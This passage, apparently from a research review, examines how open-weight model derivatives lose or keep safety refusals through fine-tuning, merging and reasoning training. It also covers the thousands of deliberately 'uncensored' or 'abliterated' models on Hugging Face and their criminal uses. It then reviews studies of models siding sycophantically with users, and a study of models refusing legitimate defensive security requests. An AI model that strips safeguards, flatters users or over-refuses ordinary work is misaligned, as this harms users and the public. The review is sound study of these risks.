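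The model, the datasets and the general method are the same, and both teams used requests from a collection called AdvBench, on which Asif and Mohammadi Amiri found 36% compliance after maths training. That leaves a few possible explanations:

- **Scoring.** Cao and colleagues put evasive answers in a category of their own and counted them as safe. In the other study, the rates of compliance and refusal always add up to 100%, so some evasive or muddled answers may have counted as compliance. A model fresh from 1,600 maths problems could well produce such answers.
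- **Length of training.** 1,600 examples is less than a fifth of GSM8K, and longer training may do more damage. In one training run that Asif and Mohammadi Amiri describe, compliance was 17% at checkpoint 200 and 41% at checkpoint 1,000, although that run may have used different data.
- **Starting point.** In the same run, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 7% of requests before any training, ten times the rate in the other study. The two tests were probably not equally strict.

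Prompt format is unlikely to explain Cao and colleagues' results. They used each model's standard chat format throughout, which should have made their results worse. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), a Mistral model trained on maths complied with 7.7% of AdvBench requests when the training and test prompts had the same format, and with 0.8% or 2.1% when the formats differed.

In *What is in Your Safe Data?* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model on only 100 maths problems, and how harmful it became depended on which 100 they picked. This probably means that maths problems can weaken refusal, but less reliably than general instructions do. Training on maths is therefore not enough reason to assume that a derivative still refuses harmful requests.

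### The choice of training method

Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA in the two models where Cao and colleagues tried both. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) compared four methods that train far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. LoRA and IA³ are adapters. IA³ learns multipliers that turn parts of the model's internal activity up or down. Prompt-tuning and P-tuning leave the model itself unchanged and learn extra input to put before the user's text.

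The researchers applied these methods to a Llama, a Qwen, a Mistral and a Gemma model, using two popular conversation datasets. They discarded 29 of the resulting models, which crashed or could no longer hold a conversation, and tested the other 235 on 330 harmful prompts. The share of safe replies fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. The median model became slightly safer with LoRA and IA³, while the two prompt-based methods tended to reduce safety and had less predictable results. Of the four parent models, only Gemma had derivatives that became significantly less safe on average, while the safety of Mistral's derivatives varied most.

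The averages hide some changes on particular topics. Replies about fraud, privacy violations, adult content and child abuse became less safe overall, while replies about malware became safer.

The riskier methods are rare on Hugging Face. Taraghi and colleagues collected the settings of almost 50,000 adapters there and found that 96% used LoRA. This doesn't show that most adapters are safe, because LoRA was harmless in their experiment but produced the large losses with the first three datasets of the November study. The training data might explain the difference, since both of the datasets Taraghi and colleagues used may include some polite refusals. One consists of ChatGPT conversations filtered for quality, and the other pairs each prompt with the reply that GPT-4 scored highest for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Smaller changes to the models could also explain it, because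 most of their runs used a learning rate one-tenth of that in the November study. However, they found that raising the learning rate made little difference among the models that still worked.

### Derivatives that people have published

Researchers chose the training data in all these experiments, so finding out what happens on a hub requires testing models that other people have made and uploaded. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, did this for small models on Hugging Face. They began with about 2,700 derivatives of four base models with 1 to 2 billion weights, used a language model to grade how well the model cards described the training, and picked a varied set from the best documented. They compared eight models with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four with Qwen3-1.7B, using five collections of harmful prompts to score safety out of 100.

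The average safety score was 4.9 points lower than the original's in the Llama group and 0.7 points higher in the Qwen group. The Llama figure overstates what derivatives lose, because one of the eight models is the version from before Meta's instruction and safety training rather than a derivative of the Instruct model. That model has the lowest safety score in the group. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points and the median is 2.0.

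The sample is also unrepresentative, which could bias the result in either direction. People who write a thorough model card may take more care over safety, which would make the hub look safer than it is. But the researchers deliberately included some models whose makers had removed refusals or trained on harmful data. With seven true derivatives in one group and four in the other, a single model can shift its group's average a lot.

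A higher safety score isn't always an improvement, because a model that refuses a large share of all requests will do well on any test that only counts refusals of harmful ones. One Qwen derivative, built to call software functions, scored 18 points higher than its parent on safety but 30 points lower on accepting harmless requests.

Results for published medical models are similarly mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares several with their parents as possible controllers for care robots. Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than their parents, while UltraMedical was consistently safer. So the few published derivatives tested so far seem to lose less safety than models trained on Alpaca in a laboratory, but they are far too few to show what is typical.

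### Models trained to reason

Many recent derivatives have had extra training to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) mostly found that models with this training were worse at spotting harmful requests. On two sets of such requests, two reasoning models with 1.5 billion weights gave unsafe answers 54–58% of the time, compared with 6–22% for small Qwen2.5 and Llama models without the extra training.

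That comparison mixes models from different families, so it can't show how reasoning training changes a given parent model. A better comparison is between VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-3B, the model its makers started from. VibeThinker's final answers were unsafe 16.6% of the time, compared with 12.3% for Qwen's. This is only one pair, tested on 200 requests. In a larger test, VibeThinker also failed to reach a final answer for more than a third of the requests in one set, which is not the same as refusing them.

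The OLMo 3 models allow a comparison between siblings, because their developers trained an Instruct version and a Think version from the same base.

| OLMo 3 7B | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Think is less safe than Instruct on both sets of requests, but both models are far safer than the base model. The developers used different data for the two versions, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference in safety.

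Some of the effect may not come from training. Users of Qwen3 can switch its reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of the model and found that, at every size, the share of unsafe final answers was higher with reasoning on, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. The gap was wider when they also counted harmful material in the reasoning, which people who run an open-weight model can usually read. A reasoning derivative could therefore be less safe than its parent partly because it reasons, even if training did not weaken its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

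### Merging with an unsafe parent

In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues warned that one unsafe parent can make a merged model unsafe, because merging can pass on bad behaviour along with skills. The arithmetic of merging helps explain this. Suppose we merge a chat model *C* with its base model *B*, which has had no safety training. The result is *B* + λ(*C* − *B*), where λ is the share of the chat model. The difference *C* − *B* includes the changes made by safety training, so any λ below 1 dilutes those changes.

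*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tests this on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, for values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9. As the untreated model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell towards that model's level. Hazardous knowledge hardly changed, as we would expect if the untreated model already had it.

The paper calls the untreated model a "safety floor". Anyone can already download that model, so a merge that is no less safe adds no new danger. This argument is reasonable for people seeking an unsafe model, but it doesn't address the risk to people who download the merge expecting it to behave like the chat model. Merging also doesn't guarantee that the result will behave no worse than its worst parent, because a model's behaviour isn't a simple average of its weights. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that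 merges may show unsafe behaviour that none of their parents had.

When all the parents are safe, merging seems to do little harm to safety. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five specialised models in all ten possible pairs, and the merged models complied with almost no plain harmful requests. *SafeMERGE* (2025) also describes a way to restore refusal after maths training by merging selected layers.

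Merging also needn't lower a population's average refusal rate. If one parent refuses 90% of harmful requests and the other refuses 10%, a merge that refuses 50% is 40 points below one and 40 above the other. When the merge is counted as half a descendant of each parent, these differences cancel, and it contributes nothing to the transmission term. Merging would lower the average only if merges tended to refuse less than the midpoint between their parents, and there seem to be no measurements of this on a hub.

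### A decline that needs no preference

Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests even when nobody intends it. Cao and colleagues made 15 LoRA children from each of their eight parent models. Because every parent had the same number of children, the selection term in the Price equation is zero, and the whole rise in harmful compliance among the 120 children is due to transmission. With instruction data, the change had a consistent direction, which makes it transmission bias. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised compliance by at least 10 points in every LoRA run on the seven models in the main experiment.

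The strength of the bias on Hugging Face depends on what people train on and how, and no study has measured it in a representative sample. The experiments with Alpaca suggest a loss of tens of points per generation, while the published Llama derivatives suggest two or three. Either loss would lower average refusal over time if it continued each generation and new base models didn't offset it.

### Do the losses add up?

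No study seems to have tracked refusal behaviour through several generations of a real model family on a hub, so we don't know whether the losses accumulate.

Whether safety losses accumulate over generations matters a great deal for model families with many generations. If each generation lost a fifth of the refusals it inherited, the descendants of a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests would refuse 63% after two generations and 32% after five. If nearly all the damage happened in the first generation, later generations would be about as safe as the first. And if some developers add safety examples, refusal could recover in some branches of a family while it declines in others.

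The closest evidence comes from models trained twice. Zhang and colleagues first trained a Mistral chat model to prefer safe replies, and it then gave harmful replies to 0.06% of requests. After a second round of training on 10,000 harmless Alpaca examples, the rate was 75%. The equivalent on a hub would be one developer publishing a safety-trained child model and another fine-tuning it into a general-purpose grandchild. The second developer might assume that the grandchild had inherited the safety.

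That experiment includes only one round of harmless training, so it doesn't show whether a second would do further damage. However, models whose refusals are already weak can lose more of them. In the same study, an Alpaca model gave harmful replies to 66% of requests after its safety training and to 87% after the harmless round. Ministral-8B initially complied with 24% of harmful requests, and this rose to 92% in one of the November runs. These parents had weak refusals because of how their developers trained them, but a derivative whose refusals an earlier fine-tune has weakened might also lose more.

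Some of the damage happens within the first 200 examples. In the LoRA runs that ended with weaker refusal, the median separation just before the answer had fallen to 0.50 by then, close to its final 0.45. Harmful compliance rose more slowly, reaching 9 of its eventual 22-point increase. This suggests that even a short round of fine-tuning can start the decline, and that the model's internal state may level off before its behaviour does. But one long run differs from several generations of fine-tuning, in which different people train on different data and each may start again with a high learning rate.

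A direct test would take fairly few resources. Researchers could pick families with several recorded generations, leave out models whose makers deliberately removed refusals, and give every remaining model the same few hundred harmful and harmless requests. The early generations deserve the most attention, because most of a family may descend from one or two early fine-tunes, as in IBM's granite-3.1 family.

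## Models altered on purpose to stop refusing

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal by accident, but thousands of models on Hugging Face refuse very little because people deliberately altered them. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove most of its refusals for little money. People publish the altered models under labels such as "uncensored" and "abliterated", and others compress and republish them.

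In the Price equation, making an uncensored model counts as transmission, even though it is deliberate, because the child refuses less than its parent. Selection acts only if uncensored models have more copies, users or children than similar models that still refuse. The number of uncensored models therefore reflects how often people make and copy them, but not whether selection favors them.

### Why the counts differ

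10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026) has the most detailed count of uncensored models. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific makers had published. GPT-5 then classified the 17,727 results. Among uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026, it identified 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. It rejected 30% of the results as irrelevant. Nobody compared its decisions with human judgement, so we don't know how many models it misclassified.

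Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 8,608 models six months earlier, without separating originals from copies. The total covers text-generating models whose name, tags or model card contained one of 18 search terms. Some terms, such as "roleplay" and "unlock", also fit models that refuse normally.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of cybercrime, found a higher number of uncensored models, 11,598, at an even earlier date. The researchers linked about 17,000 language models to their recorded parents and training data, then trained a classifier to identify the uncensored ones from these links. It could catch a model whose card didn't mention refusals but named a toxic dataset. However, their definition includes any model without proper safeguards, even if nobody removed them. The most downloaded "uncensored" model on their list, Mistral-7B-v0.1,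 never had safeguards. Seven of their top ten are developers' own releases from Mistral and EleutherAI, a research group, and those seven account for about 40% of the list's downloads. The researchers also date the first 36 uncensored models to 2 March 2022, but Hugging Face assigns that date to older models by default.

Journalists have mostly counted models by their labels. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, compared with about 600 in 2024. The label was new in 2024, so part of the increase may reflect a change in what such models are called. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reported that more than 6,500 models had at least one of three such labels in July.

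| Source | Counted up to | Models | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Originals, copies and models that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Originals and copies that match a search term |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 | Originals only |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,182 | Originals, compressed copies and merges |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | More than 6,500 | Models with one of three labels |

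The newest figure is about half of 10a Labs' total, although people were still making uncensored models at a high rate. Some uploaders probably don't use the labels, and one account's 936 copies have disappeared from the site since 10a Labs collected its data. Whether the numbers rise or fall over time depends on which ones are compared.

### How much uncensored models still refuse

A model labelled uncensored may still refuse harmful requests. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models fully or partly complied with 80.0% of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. (10a Labs, citing the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, gives 74.1% for the altered models.) Lin and colleagues tested 84 uncensored models and 22 others on 55 harmful requests. The uncensored models answered without a refusal phrase 69.3% of the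 time, and the others 23.1%. The uncensored models answered 89% of the requests about malware but 40% of those for adult content.

The typical uncensored model therefore still refuses between a fifth and a third of harmful requests. Sokhansanj's figure may be a little high for the whole population, because the sample favoured large and recent models. One supposedly abliterated model in Han and Takahashi's audit scored only 1.9 points lower on safety than its parent, a smaller drop than the average for its group, which consisted mainly of models trained for other purposes.

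Makers of these models advertise low refusal rates much as other developers advertise benchmark scores. According to Stokel-Walker, one account claims that its version of GLM-5.3, a large Chinese model, refuses 7.5% of harmful requests.

### A small share of the hub

Hugging Face had more than 2 million public models in 2025, so the 12,182 originals, copies and merges make up at most 0.6% of the site. Sokhansanj's 8,608 models had only 43.1 million downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone, though about a tenth of the 8,608 had no download figure and weren't counted.

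The share of the whole hub understates how common these models are among chatbots, because many models on the hub aren't chatbots. A single family of language models gives a better picture. Going by the shares that 10a Labs gives for each base family, about 3,750 of its entries descend from Qwen, or roughly 3% of the 113,000 Qwen descendants in Hugging Face's spring count. If these refuse 46 to 61 percentage points less often than ordinary models, as the two tests suggest, they lower the family's average refusal rate by 1.5 to 2 points. The few published Llama derivatives that anyone has tested lost a similar two or three points. So deliberate removal, which gets most of the attention, may lower the average no more than careless fine-tuning does. But people worry about uncensored models because someone who wants help with a crime needs only one, whatever the average is.

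### Makers and copiers

10a Labs identified at least 1,055 accounts that make uncensored models and at least 1,011 that compress and republish them. Only 24% of the makers do both. Most makers (61%) had published just one uncensored model, while the 22 most active accounts had made 31% of the originals.

Until late 2025, removing refusals took some knowledge of how a model works inside. Then a free program automated the job. People published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before the program and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of makers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055. About half of the people who used the program published more than one model, compared with a quarter to a third of those who used fine-tuning.

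Automation probably accounts for most of the rise. In the first quarter of 2026, the program produced 54% of new originals. If total output was about 338 a month, people were making about 155 a month in other ways, which is still well above 89. Some of those 155 may have come from the program too, since a fifth of all originals carry no sign of how they were made. Output may also have been growing already, which a 22-month average would hide.

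A few accounts dominate the compressing of uncensored models far more than the making of them. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies, and the largest alone produced 36%. That account takes requests from the public, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. Another of the three belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds. Only 364 of those were uncensored, so he evidently wasn't looking for uncensored models in particular.

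It is less clear whether the largest account set out to publish uncensored models. 10a Labs reports that 80% of that account's output is uncensored. It gives 6% for the student's account, but 364 out of 26,000 is 1.4%, so these percentages may cover only part of what each account has published. If the largest account also converts nearly everything people ask for, many of its uncensored copies are a by-product of a general service.

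Companies take part as well. One company that sells access to AI models paid a well-known hobbyist to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model with 24 billion weights, and reported that the uncensored version refuses 2.2% of the time. Other accounts then published 73 compressed copies of it.

### Sizes and base models

Uncensored models tend to be small enough for a home computer. Those with 3 to 8 billion weights make up 41% of 10a Labs' entries, and the most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion. Llama and Qwen are the most common base models, each accounting for roughly 30% of the entries.

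Chinese models were the base for 1% of new uncensored uploads at the start of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs argues that people alter Qwen because it is widely used, not because they prefer Chinese models for this purpose. Lambert and Brand's finding that 70% of all new derivatives in February 2026 had a Chinese base supports this. Their count leaves out repackaged copies, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable, but people who remove refusals seem, if anything, less inclined than others to start from a Chinese model.

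Some base models may also be harder to alter. Microsoft's Phi family fell from 3.5% of Sokhansanj's models before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's specialised training may embed its safety behaviour more deeply. Nobody has tested this, and Phi may instead have become less popular.

### Applications, and why ease of installation matters

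10a Labs searched GitHub, the main website for sharing code, to find out what people build with these models. It found 1,643 projects that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, cybersecurity tools and programs for processing documents 16% each, and sexual role-play and stories about 6%.

10a Labs classed 411 of the projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. This broad category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a lot of pornography. Nine projects were dedicated malware generators. The company called the other 75% ambiguous, because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Few of the projects seem to have many users. They had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of likes) in total, an average of about seven each.

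People created about 30 such projects a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the new program greatly increased the number of uncensored models on Hugging Face, so the extra supply can't have started it. 10a Labs links the growth to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a compressed model with a single command. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the projects, while 14% have instructions for downloading a model directly from Hugging Face.

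A developer who writes a chatbot for other people to install needs a model that runs easily on users' computers. Once one suitable model can be installed with a single command, another 300 uncensored versions of Llama and Qwen add little. One family of uncensored models was in Ollama's standard library, and 30% of the projects use it. Fewer than 7% use models from the maker with the most compressed copies on Hugging Face, about 1,800.

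However, those 7% have 37% of all the stars. Ease of installation predicts well how many projects use a model, but the most popular projects often use a model that people had to go and find. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks, because AI coding assistants were making all kinds of software quicker to write in 2025, and 10a Labs has no comparison with projects built on ordinary models. People who run ordinary models at home use Ollama too, so the 43% may just be typical of home users.

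If developers do pick whatever is easiest to install, some will end up with an uncensored model without caring about refusals. The document-processing programs are likely examples, as few people need a model without safeguards to summarise invoices. 10a Labs maintains that the lack of safeguards is a deliberate choice in all the ambiguous projects, but in some it seems more likely that the developers chose a model because it was convenient to download, and it happened to have a low refusal rate.

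### Reasons for wanting them

People who defend computer networks have reason to complain about refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models with ordinary safety training refused 43.8% of legitimate requests for help with making a system harder to attack, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 22.7% of those about assessing vulnerabilities. The models refused requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded ones, even when the purpose was clearly defensive. Explaining that the work was authorised made refusal more likely, perhaps because people trying to trick a model use the same excuse.

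A researcher told NPR that law enforcement agencies may want a model that will play a terrorist planning an attack. Novelists and role-players want scenes that an ordinary model won't write. Erotic role-play and storytelling were among the services offered by the 52 web applications that Lin and colleagues traced to uncensored models.

Some makers object to the refusals on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the program that automated the work, told NPR that a "very small set of entities" now decides what is acceptable. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power forever. He told Stokel-Walker that a model without refusals is just "an answering machine". According to the Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), Weidmann also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. There seem to be no figures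 to support or refute this.

A survey of people who use ordinary chatbots suggests what else might be behind the demand. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 28% of about 900 people had deliberately tried to get round a chatbot's restrictions. Entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and wanting specific information were about equally common reasons. People who go to the trouble of installing an uncensored model probably have stronger motives, but curiosity must account for some of the downloads.

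Privacy only partly explains why people choose uncensored models. Any open-weight model run on your own computer keeps your conversations from its developer, whether or not it has been altered to stop refusing. Privacy is therefore a reason to choose an uncensored model only for people who have private questions that ordinary models refuse.

### Documented harms

The clearest evidence of harm comes from services that people have built and sold. Some web applications in Lin and colleagues' study offered malicious code, and some offered sexual role-play involving children. On three underground forums, the researchers found 32 listings related to uncensored models, and experienced members were teaching newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for commercial crime tools. NPR reports that a cybercrime forum user who wanted AI to make scam calls was told to try Weidmann's program. In a chat room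 for Islamic State supporters, someone claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about the explosives needed to destroy a building.

*Guardrails Under Test* describes a 2026 trial by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet. The organisation sent terrorism-related requests to 27 models. Two of them had had their safeguards removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The others were not very safe either. Across all 27 models, only 57% of replies were full refusals, and another 15% warned about the danger and then gave the information anyway. Compliance was 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. For someone willing to lie about their reasons, the gain from switching to an uncensored model is therefore smaller than it appears from the 89% and 100% compliance rates.

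Sceptics argue that terrorists prefer cheap, simple and familiar tools, and that AI has so far made their work more efficient without transforming it. The article accepts most of this but concludes that uncensored models would suit terrorists, because a model on a private computer is cheap and simple, and nobody can monitor it or cut off access. This is a good reason to think terrorists might use such models, but it isn't evidence that they have. The article cites a tally of more than 30 plots and attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which people got practical help from AI. It doesn't break down how many involved uncensored models, and people have also used ordinary chatbots to plan violence.

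There is good evidence that criminals want these models and some that they use them, but hardly any that the models have been decisive in a serious crime. The absence of cases isn't very reassuring, because a model run on a home computer leaves no records with a developer. The danger also grows as base models become more capable. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed.

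Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it matters that anyone can download the finished model, though he acknowledges that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. The number of people making these models grew after the process was automated, which supports his view. Many people who might have been able to do it before evidently didn't until it became easy.

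### Does removing refusal help a model spread?

10a Labs' best-known figure is an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each original uncensored model. This would be evidence that selection favors uncensored models only if similar models that still refuse had fewer copies, and nobody seems to have published that comparison.

Ordinary models are also copied. IBM's granite-3.1 had 13 quantized copies, and Lambert and Brand note that repackaged copies are especially common for small, popular models. A large share of uncensored models are small and come from popular bases, so we would expect them to have many copies even if nobody cared about refusals. But granite-3.1 is an official release from a famous company, while most uncensored models come from hobbyists, so the average for ordinary hobbyist models could be well below 2.4.

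The average also hides a large difference among the uncensored models. One maker's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each on average, while the remaining originals averaged fewer than two. All these models are supposed to refuse rarely, so the difference must come from something else, such as the maker's reputation or choice of base models.

Copying also doesn't seem to have kept pace with the surge in output. At the peak in early 2026, people uploaded 879 to 1,077 uncensored models of all kinds a month. If about 340 to 370 of these were originals, each had at most about two copies. The ratio could be low because models published in February had little time to attract copies by early March. Limited demand, spread across many near-identical models, could also explain it.

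The closest thing to a like-for-like comparison comes from *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024), which happens to list monthly downloads for the models it tested. Among them were two hobbyist versions of Llama-2-7B, an uncensored one with 1,257 downloads and an ordinary one with 640. Meta's own chat version, which refuses a great deal, had 627,494. One pair can't show that low refusal doubles a model's downloads, and Meta's much higher figure shows that being an official release can affect downloads far more.

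There is better evidence that people dislike being refused. In the experiment in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants rated outright refusals far below full answers, and rated refusals with an explanation somewhat higher than outright ones. The chatbot's response accounted for about 22% of the variation in participants' ethical judgements, and the user's intentions accounted for 0.04%. But most people seldom ask for anything a model would refuse, so even a strong dislike of refusals may have little effect on which model they download.

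Hosting services may even select against uncensored models. When Sokhansanj looked at OpenRouter in October 2025, only one of its 529 models was uncensored. That probably has more to do with hosting companies' concerns about reputation and legal liability than with what customers want. It still keeps uncensored models out of a large part of the market, whatever their appeal to people who run models at home.

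A proper test would match each uncensored model with an ordinary fine-tune of the same parent, released in the same month by an account with a similar following, and compare their downloads, copies and children. It would also have to control for documentation. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 66,909 models on Hugging Face and found that the length of the model card, the length of its structured fields and the number of code examples were among the best predictors of popularity. If makers of uncensored models write longer or shorter cards than other hobbyists, that alone could produce a difference in downloads. The test would also need to measure refusal directly, because a model's label can be a poor guide to its behaviour.

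Compressed copies rarely have descendants, so fine-tunes and merges matter more for the next generation of models. 10a Labs doesn't count fine-tunes made from uncensored parents, but it found 547 merges, about one for every six originals. The most compliant model in Sokhansanj's test was a merge, and it refused less than the one parent that was also in the test. People may choose an uncensored parent for a merge because of its writing style or reasoning, and the merge can then introduce low refusal into a family whose other members refuse normally.

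## Sycophancy, warmth and role-play

People who want a model that never refuses go looking for one. Hardly anybody goes looking for a model that flatters them, but sycophancy could spread anyway if people respond well to it. The argument goes like this:

1. People rate agreeable answers higher than critical ones.
2. Developers train models on such ratings, and users go back to the models they like.
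3. Models that agree with their users therefore gain users and descendants, and the average model becomes more sycophantic.

The evidence gets thinner with each step.

### How people rate agreement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models, seven of them open-weight. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

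The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

After these live chats, people rated the quality of the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again, differences of roughly half a point on seven-point scales. Those who used it were also more convinced that they had been right, and less willing to apologise or make amends. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective" or "honest", so people who want honest advice may still prefer them.

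In the preprint of the same title, however, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which few chatbots would do by default. They had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore show that people would rather hear that they were right than that they were wrong, but not that they prefer a flatterer to a tactful adviser who points out a mistake. Participants also didn't have to choose between two models, and saying you would use a chatbot again is easier than switching to it.

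One of the experiments also varied the tone, making some replies warm and informal and others machine-like. In both tones, people favored replies that agreed with them. Tone itself had no significant effect on how they rated the quality of a reply or on whether they would come back.

### Training on approval

Ratings can change a model directly, because developers commonly train models to produce replies that people rate highly. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too heavily. OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

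*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested how training for audience approval affects two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote competing messages about the same product, election candidate or news story. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people who picked the message they preferred, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the winners. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked new messages for problems. The ranges below cover both versions.

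| Messages with the problem | Qwen3-8B, before and after | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9%, 1.3–1.4% | 2.3%, 2.4–2.6% |
| Populist campaign messages | 26.7%, 29.9–30.0% | 23.0%, 24.5–25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7%, 7.0–7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media posts encouraging harm | 1.6%, 1.7–1.9% | 1.0%, 1.2–1.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7%, 4.0–4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5–6.6% |

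The problems became more common in 18 of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original. Most increases were small in absolute terms, even where the relative increase was large. For example, the 188.6% rise in disinformation that El and Zou report in their abstract is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts.

It's less clear that audience approval caused these changes. If audiences were rewarding false claims, we would expect success and falsehood to rise together. But Qwen's misleading sales pitches became about 50% more common even though simulated customers preferred its new pitches to the old ones only 50.1–50.5% of the time, and Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. The main results also compare trained models only with untrained ones. Adding models trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change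 comes from the training itself, as the neutral condition does in the simulated market.

The simulated audience seems to have predicted human preferences fairly well. When El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, people preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). But the experiment supports the claim about sycophancy only by analogy, because it measured deception and populism, and a model that learns to please a crowd may not learn to agree with one person.

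### Deference from a reward for correct answers

Sycophancy can also increase when nobody rewards approval. Soubki and colleagues, who studied hitchhiking (the spread of a trait that nobody selected), showed this with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model.

1. Give the model arithmetic questions with four possible answers, and add a hint from the user, such as "Another person suggested D."
2. Have it write eight responses to each question, and reward the correct ones, whether or not they agree with the hint.
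3. Repeat this for 100 rounds of 16 new questions, with hints that are right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. Train other copies without hints.
4. Test the model on 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. Deference is how much more often it picks a wrong answer when the hint names that answer than when the hint names the other one.

They trained three copies in each condition.

| Hints correct during training | Copies that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
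|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

Deference took over only when the hints were right more than 25% of the time, which is the accuracy of guessing among four options. A model that can't yet do the sum earns more reward by copying such a hint than by guessing, and training then makes copying more likely. But once a model has learned arithmetic, copying even a hint that is 90% accurate earns less reward than calculating. Copies of the model trained without hints reached 99% accuracy, so the task was within its ability. Early luck may have decided which copies learned to calculate and which learned to copy the hints.

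Three copies per condition are too few to estimate how often this happens, and following a hint about a sum is very different from praising someone's bad business plan. The mechanism could still be common. People who ask a model for help with their own work are often right about it, so a developer who rewards only correct answers may also reward agreement. The risk should be greatest on hard problems, where agreeing with the user is more likely to produce the right answer than the model's own attempt.

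### What warmth training does

Making a model friendlier can also make it more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 3,667 exchanges from real conversations with chatbots and rewrote the replies to be warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open-weight models on the result. They used LoRA adapters for the open-weight models, which were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

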